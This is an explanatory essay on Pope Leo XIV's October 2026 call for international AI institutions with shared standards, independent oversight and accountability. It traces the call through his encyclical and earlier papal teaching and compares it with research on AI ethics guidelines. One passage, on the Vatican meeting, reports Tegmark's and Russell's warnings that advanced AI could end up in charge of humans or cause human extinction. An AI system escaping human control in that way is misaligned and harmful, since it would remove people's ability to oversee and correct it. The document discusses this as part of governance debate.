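# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 call for international institutions to put AI ethics into practice

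## What the Pope said on 30 October 2026, and to whom

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, told a group of artificial intelligence researchers at the Vatican that people already know many of the ethical principles AI development should follow but lack institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He said this would take shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability. He made these points in one paragraph of a short speech, and in that paragraph he named no organisation and proposed no treaty.

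Leo, an American, became pope in May 2025. According to Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), he chose his name partly to honour Leo XIII, who as pope championed workers' rights while the world was moving to an industrial economy. He has implied that AI is bringing on a similar change. Besides teaching Catholics, a pope heads the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, which has standing in international law and conducts diplomacy. His remarks about international institutions are therefore slightly more than outside commentary, because his diplomats deal with the governments that would have to build those institutions.

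He had written about AI at much greater length that spring in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), dated 15 May. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document. *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026), from the radio programme Science Friday, called it an open letter from the church and gave its length as 42,000 words. When the Vatican released it on 25 May, Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) led with Leo's warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel. The October speech cites the encyclical by paragraph number ("no. 64") in each of its five points.

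### The meeting

The researchers had come for a meeting called "The Future of AI", billed as a dialogue between the Vatican and the scientific world. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) describes the Academy as the Vatican's bioethics think tank. The Academy launched a statement of principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020, six years before the Pope said that many AI principles were already known. Its president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, still appeals to the statement in Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro*. The Future of Life Institute is concerned about the risks of AI, and its chairman is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

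Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists Tegmark among the participants, along with members of the Vatican's AI commission, which brings together several departments of the Holy See. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also attended. *Report from the Vatican* (2026), a post by Gary Marcus, adds Marcus himself, a cognitive scientist who built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and Valérie Pisano, who has led Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

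Tegmark and Russell both warned about where the leading AI companies are heading. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* takes their statements from the Academy's press release. Tegmark quoted unnamed chief executives as predicting that AI, not humans, will be in charge, and said the Vatican could help steer development onto a "better pro-human path". Russell said that the leading developers want to produce superhuman machines and admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. He wanted them to turn instead to systems guaranteed to stay under human control. Pegoraro was milder. He valued the day for bringing scientists, institutions and the Church together over their shared question of how to keep AI at the service of the person.

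Before the group met the Pope, Marcus gave improvised remarks at a small private session, after talks by Tegmark, Russell and Pisano. He agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission", presumably the Vatican's, "might put forward". He also agreed with Russell that the current path is untenable, and thought the industry had better recognise this soon. He accepted Pisano's point that people mistake the present course of AI for an inevitable one. Marcus openly admires Leo, whom he calls "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders", and endorses all five of the Pope's points.

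The Pope's speech reflects less of the guests' alarm than one might expect. None of his five considerations mentions extinction or superhuman machines. The closest he comes is a remark that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. Russell could agree with that, but so could someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown and worries about faulty software in hospitals.

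### The five considerations

Leo received the group in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. The Holy See published the speech under the heading *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), which simply means that he addressed it to the participants in the Academy's meeting. He thanked them for their concerns and proposals and said that not enough was being done to move in a direction everyone recognised. He also recalled that his predecessor, Pope Francis, had told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that no one should ever entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. Then he offered five considerations:

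1. The future of AI is not predetermined. People choose it, so they have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes refuse them, and the question to ask is what purpose AI should serve.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".
3. People must never delegate certain decisions. Those that touch human life, freedom or the use of force need effective human oversight, and Leo encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
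4. AI must serve the common good. In Catholic teaching the common good means the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment, and Leo drew from it the demand that the benefits of AI reach everyone fairly, above all those most in need.
5. The world needs institutions, particularly international ones, that can turn known ethical principles into practice.

The language versions differ in meaning at one point in the third consideration. The English text refers to a person on a "target list", which sounds like war. The Italian text and the Spanish text reprinted in InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) refer to a list of suspects, which sounds like police work. The principle covers both cases, since Leo mentions freedom as well as life and force.

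### The fifth consideration, clause by clause

Leo calls his last challenge, the lack of institutions, "perhaps the most urgent". The Italian has the same qualifier, *forse*. He ranks this challenge very high without definitely placing it above autonomous weapons or the unfair distribution of benefits.

"We already know many of the ethical principles", he goes on. People may still ignore the principles they know, and "many" is not all. At least one is still in dispute, since Leo holds that machines are not persons but reports that some people propose to give them rights. If only some principles are settled, an international body has to apply those and also find a way to decide the rest, or to work while its members disagree.

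Leo then says there is a need for "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice". He means institutions in general here, which could include a national regulator or a court. He then narrows this, with the word "particularly", to effective international institutions. This could mean that no such institutions exist or that some exist but are not effective, and it leaves open whether governments should strengthen an old body or found a new one. The purpose he gives these institutions is to "safeguard the global common good". "Global" extends the common good to all peoples. Read together with the fourth consideration, that probably rules out a group of rich countries that writes AI rules for its own convenience.

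Three requirements follow. Leo does not define them, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough:

- *Shared standards* are requirements that several countries or developers accept and against which someone can check conduct.
- *Independent oversight* is examination of an AI developer or user by a body that the examined party does not control.
- *Accountability* is the possibility of identifying who must explain a decision, of challenging it and of having harm repaired.

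Suppose a hospital in one country buys a system that ranks patients for treatment from a developer in another. A shared standard would set how accurate the ranking must be, and for which groups of patients, before the hospital may rely on it. Independent oversight would mean that an outsider whom neither the hospital nor the developer can dismiss tests whether the system meets the standard. If the system wrongly puts a patient at the bottom of the list, accountability would let that patient find out who has to explain the ranking and get it corrected. Without any one of these requirements, the others would be much less useful. For instance, an inspector would have only an opinion to offer if there were no standard, and a patient with a right to complain but no access to test results would struggle to show that anything went wrong.

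The English text uses "oversight" for two different things. In the third consideration it means human control over a machine's decisions, such as the doctor's power to overrule the ranking. In the fifth it means that outsiders examine the people building or using the machine. A hospital could have plenty of human control without any outside examination. In the Italian, Leo XIV uses separate terms, *controllo umano* for the doctor's role and *supervisione indipendente* for the inspector's.

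The sentence ends with the aim that decisions about "the development and use of AI" should be open to examination and, when necessary, to challenge, and should come with "appropriate remedies for any harm caused". A remedy is what an injured person can obtain, such as compensation, correction or the reversal of a decision. Referring to decisions implies that somebody made them, which fits Leo's worry in the second consideration about victims who find no human being to confront. These decisions include a company's choice to train or release a model and an army's or a bank's choice to use one. Institutions of the kind he describes would have to work both before harm occurs, through examination, and afterwards, through remedies. He does not say who may bring a challenge, before whom, or who pays.

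He also does not say whether the standards should be binding. Binding rules create legal duties, while non-binding ones are recommendations or promises. On Monday 26 October, four days before he spoke, the heads of AI companies adopted a non-binding code of conduct with the approval of US President Donald Trump, who opposes mandatory regulation, according to Agence France-Presse's *Les agents d’IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026). A voluntary code can contain shared standards, and companies that sign one can invite outside inspectors in. But they can also withdraw the invitation, and people harmed by a broken promise often have little basis to sue. Leo's demand for remedies therefore seems to require binding law, at least at the national level, though this is an inference from what he asks for, and his paragraph does not use the word "enforce".

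### What the news reports changed

Most people will have learned of the speech through a news agency, and the agencies' reports differ from its text in ways that change what the Pope appears to have asked for.

The Associated Press led with the call for institutions and quoted in full the sentence with the three requirements. Elsewhere in the story, it dropped Leo's hedges. "Perhaps the most urgent" became "most urgent" in the headline and twice in the story, and his statement that we know many of the principles became a statement that the principles are already known. These changes make Leo sound surer than he was about how the problems rank and how much work in ethics remains. AP also wrote that the challenge is to "identify" international institutions, which suggests that suitable bodies already exist and someone has to pick them. Leo said that we need them, which leaves open whether they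 exist and may be more pessimistic.

The French-language report from Agence France-Presse leads with legal personhood and comes to the fifth consideration only near the end. There it calls the challenge "urgent", dropping Leo's "perhaps" and "most", and applies the word directly to standards, oversight and accountability. It omits the sentence about international institutions, so a reader would learn that the Pope wants rules for AI but not that he wants international bodies to look after them. The opening paragraph also has him insisting that responsibility for what AI agents do must rest with their human creators. The speech refers to human responsibility in general, and the fifth consideration covers use as well as development. In the hospital example, the agency's wording would make only the developer responsible, while under Leo's the hospital could be responsible too.

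*Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, rightly puts the institutions at the top. It then makes the Pope's request more definite than it was by saying that he demanded concrete international steps to regulate AI. He used the phrase "concrete steps" about autonomous weapons. Kathpress also reports that the Pope feels unease ("Unbehagen") because there has been so little progress on standards and oversight. In the speech, he tells his listeners he thinks they share a certain sense of unease about the development of AI. Only in the next sentence does he switch to "we" and complain that too little is being done.

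## The Catholic teaching behind the call for international institutions

When Leo told the researchers that the world needs effective international institutions, he cited only no. 64 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a short paragraph that doesn't mention AI. Elsewhere in the encyclical, he argues that AI needs such institutions, drawing on what earlier popes had written about a world authority since 1963.

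### What no. 64 asks for

Leo XIV places no. 64 among the general principles of Catholic social teaching, under the common good. Just before it, he writes that public authorities must balance the interests of particular groups against the demands of justice, and in no. 64 he extends this to international politics. He thinks nations are drifting apart and becoming more aggressive, to the point where talk of a shared path to fairer development "sounds like madness", a phrase he takes from Francis. He still invites everyone to think of ways to cooperate and of "more effective international institutions".

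He says the institutions must safeguard the global common good "without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations", because peoples have a right to exist and to keep their own identity. An institution that made every country adopt one culture's view of AI would therefore not meet this requirement, even if it prevented much harm.

The two biblical stories that open the encyclical support the same condition. Leo criticizes the builders of Babel partly for choosing uniformity, with one language and one technology for everybody. He contrasts them with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section and coordinating the work. Leo seems to want an international body that works in a similar way, coordinating what others carry out. Nehemiah's example doesn't show who would settle disagreements between the participants.

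### Companies as the highest level

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities should support lower ones and not take over what the lower ones can do themselves. Pius XI formulated it in 1931. In no. 69, Leo XIV writes that the state has to intervene so that families, associations and local communities can do their part. He rejects the common use of subsidiarity as a reason to keep the state out.

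In no. 71, Leo argues that the highest level in the digital world is no longer the state but the big economic and technological companies, which set the conditions for access, decide what people see and shape their economic opportunities. He is ranking the levels by actual power rather than legal standing. If a platform changes the rule for which shops appear in its search results, it imposes that decision on shopkeepers from above, as a ministry would, but they can't vote out the people who run it.

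This changes what subsidiarity implies for regulation. A new law looks like one more intrusion on the people below when the state is at the top, but it may protect them if it forces a company at the top to open up. Leo says the principle requires transparency, accountability and participation, including independent checks, openness about algorithms, fair access to data and avenues for recourse. These measures are the closest match in the encyclical's discussion of principles to the list he gave in October. In no. 72 he asks states and "transnational institutions" to ensure fair rules, so that schools, universities, religious bodies and local associations have a voice.

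A defender of the AI companies could object that subsidiarity also protects private businesses from the state. I think Leo's argument still holds when people can't realistically escape a company's power. It is much weaker for a start-up with five employees, and he doesn't say how powerful a company has to be before it counts as the highest level.

### Speed, concentrated power and "disarming" AI

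Leo XIV makes the case for oversight in no. 106, where he observes that technology often grows faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that could govern it. Abstract appeals to ethics won't solve this problem, so he asks for strong legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that doesn't abdicate its responsibility.

One can close such a gap by building institutions faster or by using the technology more slowly. Leo allows for both, saying that prudence can "at times" mean adopting AI more slowly. This is a fairly modest request, since a health service could satisfy it by waiting a year before buying a diagnostic system, while a laboratory went on training new models.

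In nos. 108 and 109, Leo writes that AI tends to strengthen people who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups of them can influence what others read and buy and even how democracies work. He wants effective oversight of AI in which communities can make choices and corrections of their own, not merely check compliance with standards set by others. This is difficult for anyone designing an international institution, because distant experts could easily write its standards and leave others to apply them. On Leo's view, the nurses who will use a medical AI system, for example, should have a say before the standard is final.

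He says in no. 110 that AI needs "disarming", by which he means freeing it from a competitive mentality that is economic and cognitive as well as military. In this mentality, countries and companies race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to dominate. He also wants to discredit the idea that technical power brings a right to govern, and he adds that regulation alone is not enough.

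This suggests an argument for international institutions that Leo doesn't spell out. Suppose two countries each regulate AI carefully, but each believes it must stay ahead of the other. Whichever falls behind has a reason to loosen its rules. Neither can remove that pressure through its own laws, but an agreement that both could verify might reduce it. In the October speech, he cites no. 110 only when discussing autonomous weapons, so a listener who hadn't read the encyclical would miss the economic half of the idea.

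### Why the existing institutions disappoint him

Multilateralism means that many states deal with common problems through shared rules and organisations. In the encyclical's fifth chapter, which is mainly about war, Leo XIV explains why he thinks multilateralism is in crisis. The institutions meant to protect a common future have grown weaker, partly because their structure is flawed and partly because states often lack the will to support or reform them (no. 201). After 1989 the economy became global without a political framework to match. Governments now often weaken or bypass the courts that settle disputes between states or try war crimes (no. 202).

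He calls the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons an important step. More than seventy countries have backed it, and it took effect in 2021, but he says it risks remaining largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers haven't accepted it (no. 194). An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the countries that build the most capable systems didn't join.

He still calls international bodies, "particularly the United Nations", essential instruments in no. 226, but says that their present weaknesses show a need for "profound reforms". In no. 225 he asks diplomats to negotiate shared rules on digital technologies to protect civilians from cyberattacks and manipulation, and in no. 200 he calls for a shared framework, including an international one, to curb the technological arms race in war.

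In his October speech, Leo left open whether governments should strengthen an existing body or create a new one. These passages lean toward reform, although they don't rule out a new body. A new body would also face the problem Leo identifies in no. 201, because its members would be the same states that won't support the existing ones. He offers no quick solution. The institutions he cites as having limited the abuse of power, such as the Red Cross in 1863 and the Refugee Convention in 1951, all met resistance, and he stresses that such achievements are fragile (no. 123).

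### From a world authority to effective institutions

John XXIII gave the idea its classic form in his encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that some problems now affect the common good of all humanity, and that individual governments can't solve them, however good their intentions. Since political authority exists to serve the common good, he concluded, the moral order requires a public authority with worldwide reach to deal with these problems (no. 137). This authority needs the consent of all nations and may not be imposed by force (no. 138). He also hoped that the United Nations would become equal to its task.

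Benedict XVI returned to the idea in *Caritas in Veritate* in 2009, during a global recession. In no. 67 he called for a "true world political authority" whose tasks would include managing the global economy, bringing about disarmament and food security, protecting the environment and regulating migration. He went further than John XXIII by insisting that this authority be able to make all parties follow its decisions. But he also warned, in no. 57, that the governance of globalisation could become a tyranny unless it had several layers that worked together.

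Francis still called for international institutions with real power, but he moved away from the idea of a single authority above them. In *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) he wrote that a world authority regulated by law need not be held by one person, and that it should at least promote more effective world organisations with the power to provide for the global common good (no. 172). He also repeated his 2015 statement that international institutions should be able to impose sanctions. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), a shorter text on the climate crisis, he warned against confusing multilateralism with a world authority in the hands of one person or a small elite (no. 35), though he still wanted world organisations to have real authority. He also saw a role for pressure from civil society groups. They had helped bring about the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and he took this as a sign that they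 could help rebuild multilateralism (nos. 37–38).

Two months later Francis applied this to AI in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, which the Church marks on 1 January. He urged nations to adopt a "binding international treaty" regulating its development and use. States would still regulate AI at home, while international organisations would help them reach agreements and coordinate how these are applied and enforced. Over sixty years the popes had gone from calling for a general authority for all the world's shared problems to calling for a treaty on one technology. A treaty is a much smaller request, and it is easier to check whether governments have met it.

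Leo XIV is less definite than Benedict or Francis. His phrase "more effective international institutions, capable of safeguarding the global common good" closely resembles no. 172 of *Fratelli Tutti*, but leaves out the explicit reference to power and the sanctions. The footnotes to no. 64 cite other texts. His survey of earlier social teaching praises *Pacem in Terris* and *Caritas in Veritate* at some length without mentioning that both call for a world authority. He lists Francis's peace message in a footnote among earlier Church texts, but his paragraphs on AI governance and on diplomacy don't repeat its request for a treaty.

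One shouldn't read too much into this, because Leo says he can't do justice to everything his predecessors taught, and he doesn't reject a world authority or a treaty in these passages. It's also hard to see how an institution could be "effective" if every powerful state or company could ignore it without consequences. Those consequences could take many forms, including bad publicity or the loss of a market, and Leo leaves the choice to others.

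### Which tasks go up and which stay local

Catholic teaching supports a world authority even though the principle of subsidiarity favours decisions made close to the people affected. In *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII wrote that subsidiarity should govern relations between a world authority and states, just as it governs relations between a state and its citizens (no. 140). He limited the authority to problems too grave, vast or urgent for individual governments, and said its purpose is to create conditions in which governments and citizens can do their own work more safely (no. 141).

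None of these popes drew up a list for AI, but one can apply the test. These tasks seem to belong at least partly at the international level:

- limits on autonomous weapons and on AI-assisted cyberattacks, because a country that restrains itself gets no protection from one that doesn't;
- agreements to stop countries from competing by weakening their safety rules;
- testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, when a developer sells the same model everywhere and most governments have neither the experts nor the bargaining power to examine it.

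Other decisions should be made locally. Parents and teachers are better placed than an international institution to judge whether a school needs an AI tutor, and a community is better placed to decide how to use recordings of its own language.

Many cases need action at several levels at once. One example is the hospital that uses a foreign developer's system to rank patients for treatment. An international body could set a common method for measuring how often the ranking is wrong. The country's authorities would decide what error rate is acceptable, and doctors and patients should have a say in what the ranking prioritizes. A patient with a complaint should be able to go to a local court, but that court may need help from abroad to get documents from the developer.

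The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, and a higher body should accordingly try to help a lower one before taking over its decisions. If a small country can't test an AI model, the international body should first lend it testers, and take over the decision only later, if at all.

However, the principle provides a test for moving a task to a higher authority without specifying who should apply it. A world body that decides which problems are too big for states can keep expanding its own role. But if each state decides for itself, the strongest will probably conclude that they can manage frontier AI alone, and their cooperation matters most. John XXIII's insistence on consent favours the states, which guards against tyranny but lets a powerful country stay out.

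### The case against a world authority

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Catholics. George Weigel, an American Catholic writer and biographer of John Paul II, attacked the idea in *Caritas in Veritate in Gold and Red* (2009), soon after Benedict's encyclical appeared. He complained that the Vatican never explains how such an authority would operate. He also found the Vatican's faith in transnational government mysterious, given how often the Holy See has had to fight at the United Nations over the protection of life and religious freedom.

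The complaint about vagueness also applies to Leo, who describes what institutions should achieve but says little about how they would work. Perhaps a pope shouldn't do more. According to *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), a report from the Vatican's department for social questions, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, Leo said at the presentation of his encyclical on 25 May that the Church does "not possess technical answers" and doesn't want to displace the experts. That is a reasonable division of labour, but someone else still has to answer Weigel's question.

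His point about the United Nations is harder to answer. A Catholic can reply that an institution confined to AI would have less room than a general world authority to impose views on family life or religion. That is only a partial answer, because an AI body might have to decide what a medical chatbot should tell a woman who asks about abortion, and a majority of its members could adopt a standard that the Church considers gravely wrong. Leo's condition about the diversity of peoples would then protect Catholic countries, but it would equally protect countries whose practices he deplores.

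The classic worry among secular philosophers is that a world government would be despotic. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a soulless tyranny and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. But both objected to a single world government, and Rawls expected peoples to set up organisations to regulate cooperation among themselves. Their argument counts against some readings of no. 67 of Benedict's *Caritas in Veritate*, but it barely applies to an agency that inspects AI models.

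A political realist would object that great powers ignore or capture any body that gets in their way. Leo XIV partly concedes this in his remarks on the nuclear treaty. He replies that a "false realism" treats war and the rule of force as inevitable, whereas a healthy realism identifies interests and fears and then looks for credible institutions and "verifiable guarantees" (nos. 205 and 218). I find this only partly convincing. He is right that cooperation between rivals doesn't have to fail. But showing that cooperation on AI could succeed requires explaining why each leading country would gain more from letting inspectors in than from keeping them out.

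People can accept Leo's case for institutions without accepting Catholic theology. David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, and found that it closely echoes established principles of international law. However, a specialist in international law may be easier to persuade of this case than a finance minister or a general.

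### From May to October 2026

In the months after the encyclical, Leo and his diplomats returned to AI several times, making different requests of different audiences. In July the Holy See sent a message to AI for Good, a summit in Geneva organised by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (The Good Newsroom, 2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who as Secretary of State is the Pope's most senior diplomat, signed it on Leo's behalf. The message cites "troubling accounts" of the misuse of algorithms as one of the reasons for the encyclical. It also assures the summit of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" (Holy See Press Office, 2026), an offer to take part in a United Nations process that is much gentler than a demand for oversight.

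On 21 August he addressed a network of Catholic legislators who had met to discuss AI and human dignity, a theme he called "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*). According to Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, the Pope told them that algorithms are creating a new form of domination and warned of "economic colonialism". He was raising the worry about concentrated power from nos. 108 and 109 with people who can write national laws.

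In September, Leo XIV urged a conference in Rome to make innovation serve human dignity and the common good, as The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reported on the 23rd. The next day he received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) began with what AI might do for medicine, food and energy, then listed surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among its dangers. He argued that our capacity to govern wisely must grow with our power to transform the world. He later spoke of a "common plan", but for the environment rather than AI.

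The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) covered his warnings that day under a line about the Vatican calling for "binding international guardrails". His remarks on AI to the Academy are milder and concern responsibility more than law. According to the same report, he was due to speak about AI again on 25 September at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

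The October speech is short but unusually pointed compared with the teaching behind it. In no. 64 of his May encyclical, Leo XIV discussed international institutions without mentioning AI, and only invited people to think about them. In October he said the world currently needs such institutions to work on AI, and he added the independent oversight described in no. 106 and the accountability described in no. 105. He also called this "perhaps the most urgent" of his challenges, a rank it doesn't have in the encyclical, where no. 64 is one of 245 paragraphs.

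The fifth consideration also omits the condition that institutions respect the diversity of peoples, although in the fourth Leo cites nos. 71 and 72 and asks for participation at different levels of the global community. Someone who read only the October paragraph could imagine a powerful central regulator for AI, but in the encyclical Leo wants to keep many decisions from such a body.

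## How ethical principles become shared standards

Leo's fifth consideration starts from the premise that people already know many of the ethical principles AI should follow. Researchers have tested a similar claim by collecting AI ethics guidelines from around the world and counting the principles in them. Their counts mostly support Leo's premise if one compares only the names of the principles. There is much less agreement on what the principles require, and nobody can check whether a hospital or developer follows a principle without knowing what it requires.

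### What the guidelines agree on

In the best-known count of AI ethics principles, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document qualified if it came from an institution, referred to AI or a related notion in its title or description, expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers coded the texts by hand and identified eleven principles.

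| Principle | Documents that include it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, although five appear in more than half. Dignity and solidarity, which matter a great deal to Leo, appear least often. The totals also depend on how Jobin and colleagues sorted ideas into principles. They put remedy, redress and the chance to challenge a decision under justice, whereas Leo connects them with accountability.

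The documents differ on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Many call for more disclosure in the name of transparency, for example, but they differ on whether to disclose source code, the limits of a system or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Some documents name developers or designers as responsible, and others name institutions or the whole industry. They also differ on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is, an idea Leo rejects in his second consideration.

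Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) with 200 documents from 37 countries, drawn from two public collections and a web search. They found 17 principles. They also found that 98% of the documents offered guidance without legal force, sometimes alongside stricter rules, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules. Even among documents from governments, which can make law, fewer than one in five proposed them.

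A comparison by Fjeld and colleagues includes a good example of disagreement over privacy. A Chinese white paper from 2018 allowed AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to consent properly. The two countries could both sign a declaration in favour of privacy and still build incompatible systems.

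These studies are now dated. Nearly two thirds of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected are from 2017 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) provides newer evidence. They searched for a national AI strategy in 205 countries, found one in 95, and analysed 74 strategies that were public and available in English. Of these, 68 endorse the ethical use of AI and 59 include becoming a leader in AI among their goals. But only 23 include human rights as a goal, fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation.

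Faveri and Bhasin worry about "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without following through. Their method can't quite establish this. They marked each idea as present or absent, so one sentence on ethics counts as much as a chapter. A country may also have strict laws that its strategy doesn't mention. Still, the pattern matches the older studies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that the earlier guidelines converged on principles but not on how to put them into practice.

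Another reason to be careful with these totals is that they depend partly on who does the sorting. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several reviews, one of which found 22 principles where another found 17. The documents also aren't independent. If twenty governments copy the same list, the count rises by twenty, even though only one group of people has thought about it. The guidelines also come from a small part of the world. In the 2019 sample, the United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own.

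Leo's "many" is still accurate, since few governments would now openly defend an unfair or unaccountable AI system. But his "we" covers more people than the guidelines do.

### Why principles are not enough

Many AI ethics lists resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and those principles have clearly influenced how doctors behave. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked what made this possible and found that AI development lacked four things that medicine has:

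- *A common aim.* A doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main duty to shareholders, and the person whom a system ranks or scores is nobody's patient.
- *A professional history.* The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it many times. Scandals prompted some of the biggest changes in medical ethics. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable shared record of what went wrong.
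- *Methods for turning principles into practice.* Hospitals have ethics committees, and professional boards assess hard cases. Comparable methods for AI had mostly stayed in universities.
- *Accountability.* A doctor can lose the licence to practise. A professional association can expel a software engineer, who can then carry on working.

Mittelstadt's most important argument is that each step from a principle to a more specific rule needs its own justification. Words like "fairness" have several reasonable meanings that conflict. In the hospital that uses AI to rank patients, fairness could mean that the system makes mistakes equally often for old and young people, or that patients who would benefit most go first. Supporters of each rule believe in fairness, so their agreement on the principle doesn't justify either rule.

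An international institution could cite widespread agreement as its authority for promoting fairness, but it would lose that authority at about the time it wrote a rule specific enough for the hospital to follow.

He also cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of ethics makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

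Other papers find the lists more useful. *From What to How* (2019) concedes that the consensus is fragile, since the lists use slightly different terms and may not mean the same things. But it argues that people from different fields would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, until more formal standards exist, companies use their declared principles as a "North Star" for internal audits before they release a system. This gives auditors a starting point, but it also lets the company choose the principles, the auditor and what to do with the results.

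Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach to AI ethics could be called a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data AI uses. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly meets this test. It draws on ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 and makes several of their principles binding. However, it doesn't require developers to put users' interests first, as doctors must do for their patients.

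### Human oversight, from UNESCO to the hospital

Before an ethical principle can affect a hospital, legislators have to turn it into a legal requirement, and a committee of experts has to write a technical standard for meeting it. Someone then tests an AI product against the standard, and someone signs a certificate or declaration that the product passed.

Some principles go through these steps easily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches principles with legal provisions, including Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. An inspector can check whether a company does this by opening its chatbot and looking for the notice.

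Human oversight is harder to turn into a shared standard, even though nearly everyone supports it. In the Italian text of the October speech, Leo XIV asks for human control that is "efficace, informato e responsabile" (effective, informed and responsible).

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under one of its ten principles, "human oversight and determination", governments should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People may choose to give up control in limited contexts, but as a rule they shouldn't leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The rule on responsibility would stop the hospital from blaming its software when a ranking goes wrong, but the principle doesn't specify whether a nurse must look at every ranking or only the ones that patients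 dispute.

The Recommendation is non-binding. Governments are supposed to report on their progress every four years, and UNESCO offers them a readiness assessment of their laws, institutions and skills. Both depend on the government's cooperation, and UNESCO can't penalise a country that does nothing. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

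**The OECD.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. According to *Politics by Automatic Means*, they were the first AI ethics guidelines that governments signed up to. The G20 group of large economies drew on them. The original text gave a "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. A 2024 revision replaced this with human agency and oversight, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also added privacy to the heading of one principle. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) had found no privacy principle in the earlier list.

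A hospital can test whether a system can be overridden, so the OECD's 2024 text is more useful to it than UNESCO's. But the OECD's principles are non-binding too. An OECD committee reviews how governments apply them, and an online observatory has catalogued more than 1,000 AI policies from over 70 jurisdictions. The catalogue is valuable to a civil servant looking for ideas, but it covers what governments have announced rather than what a hospital does, which is what a patient would want to know.

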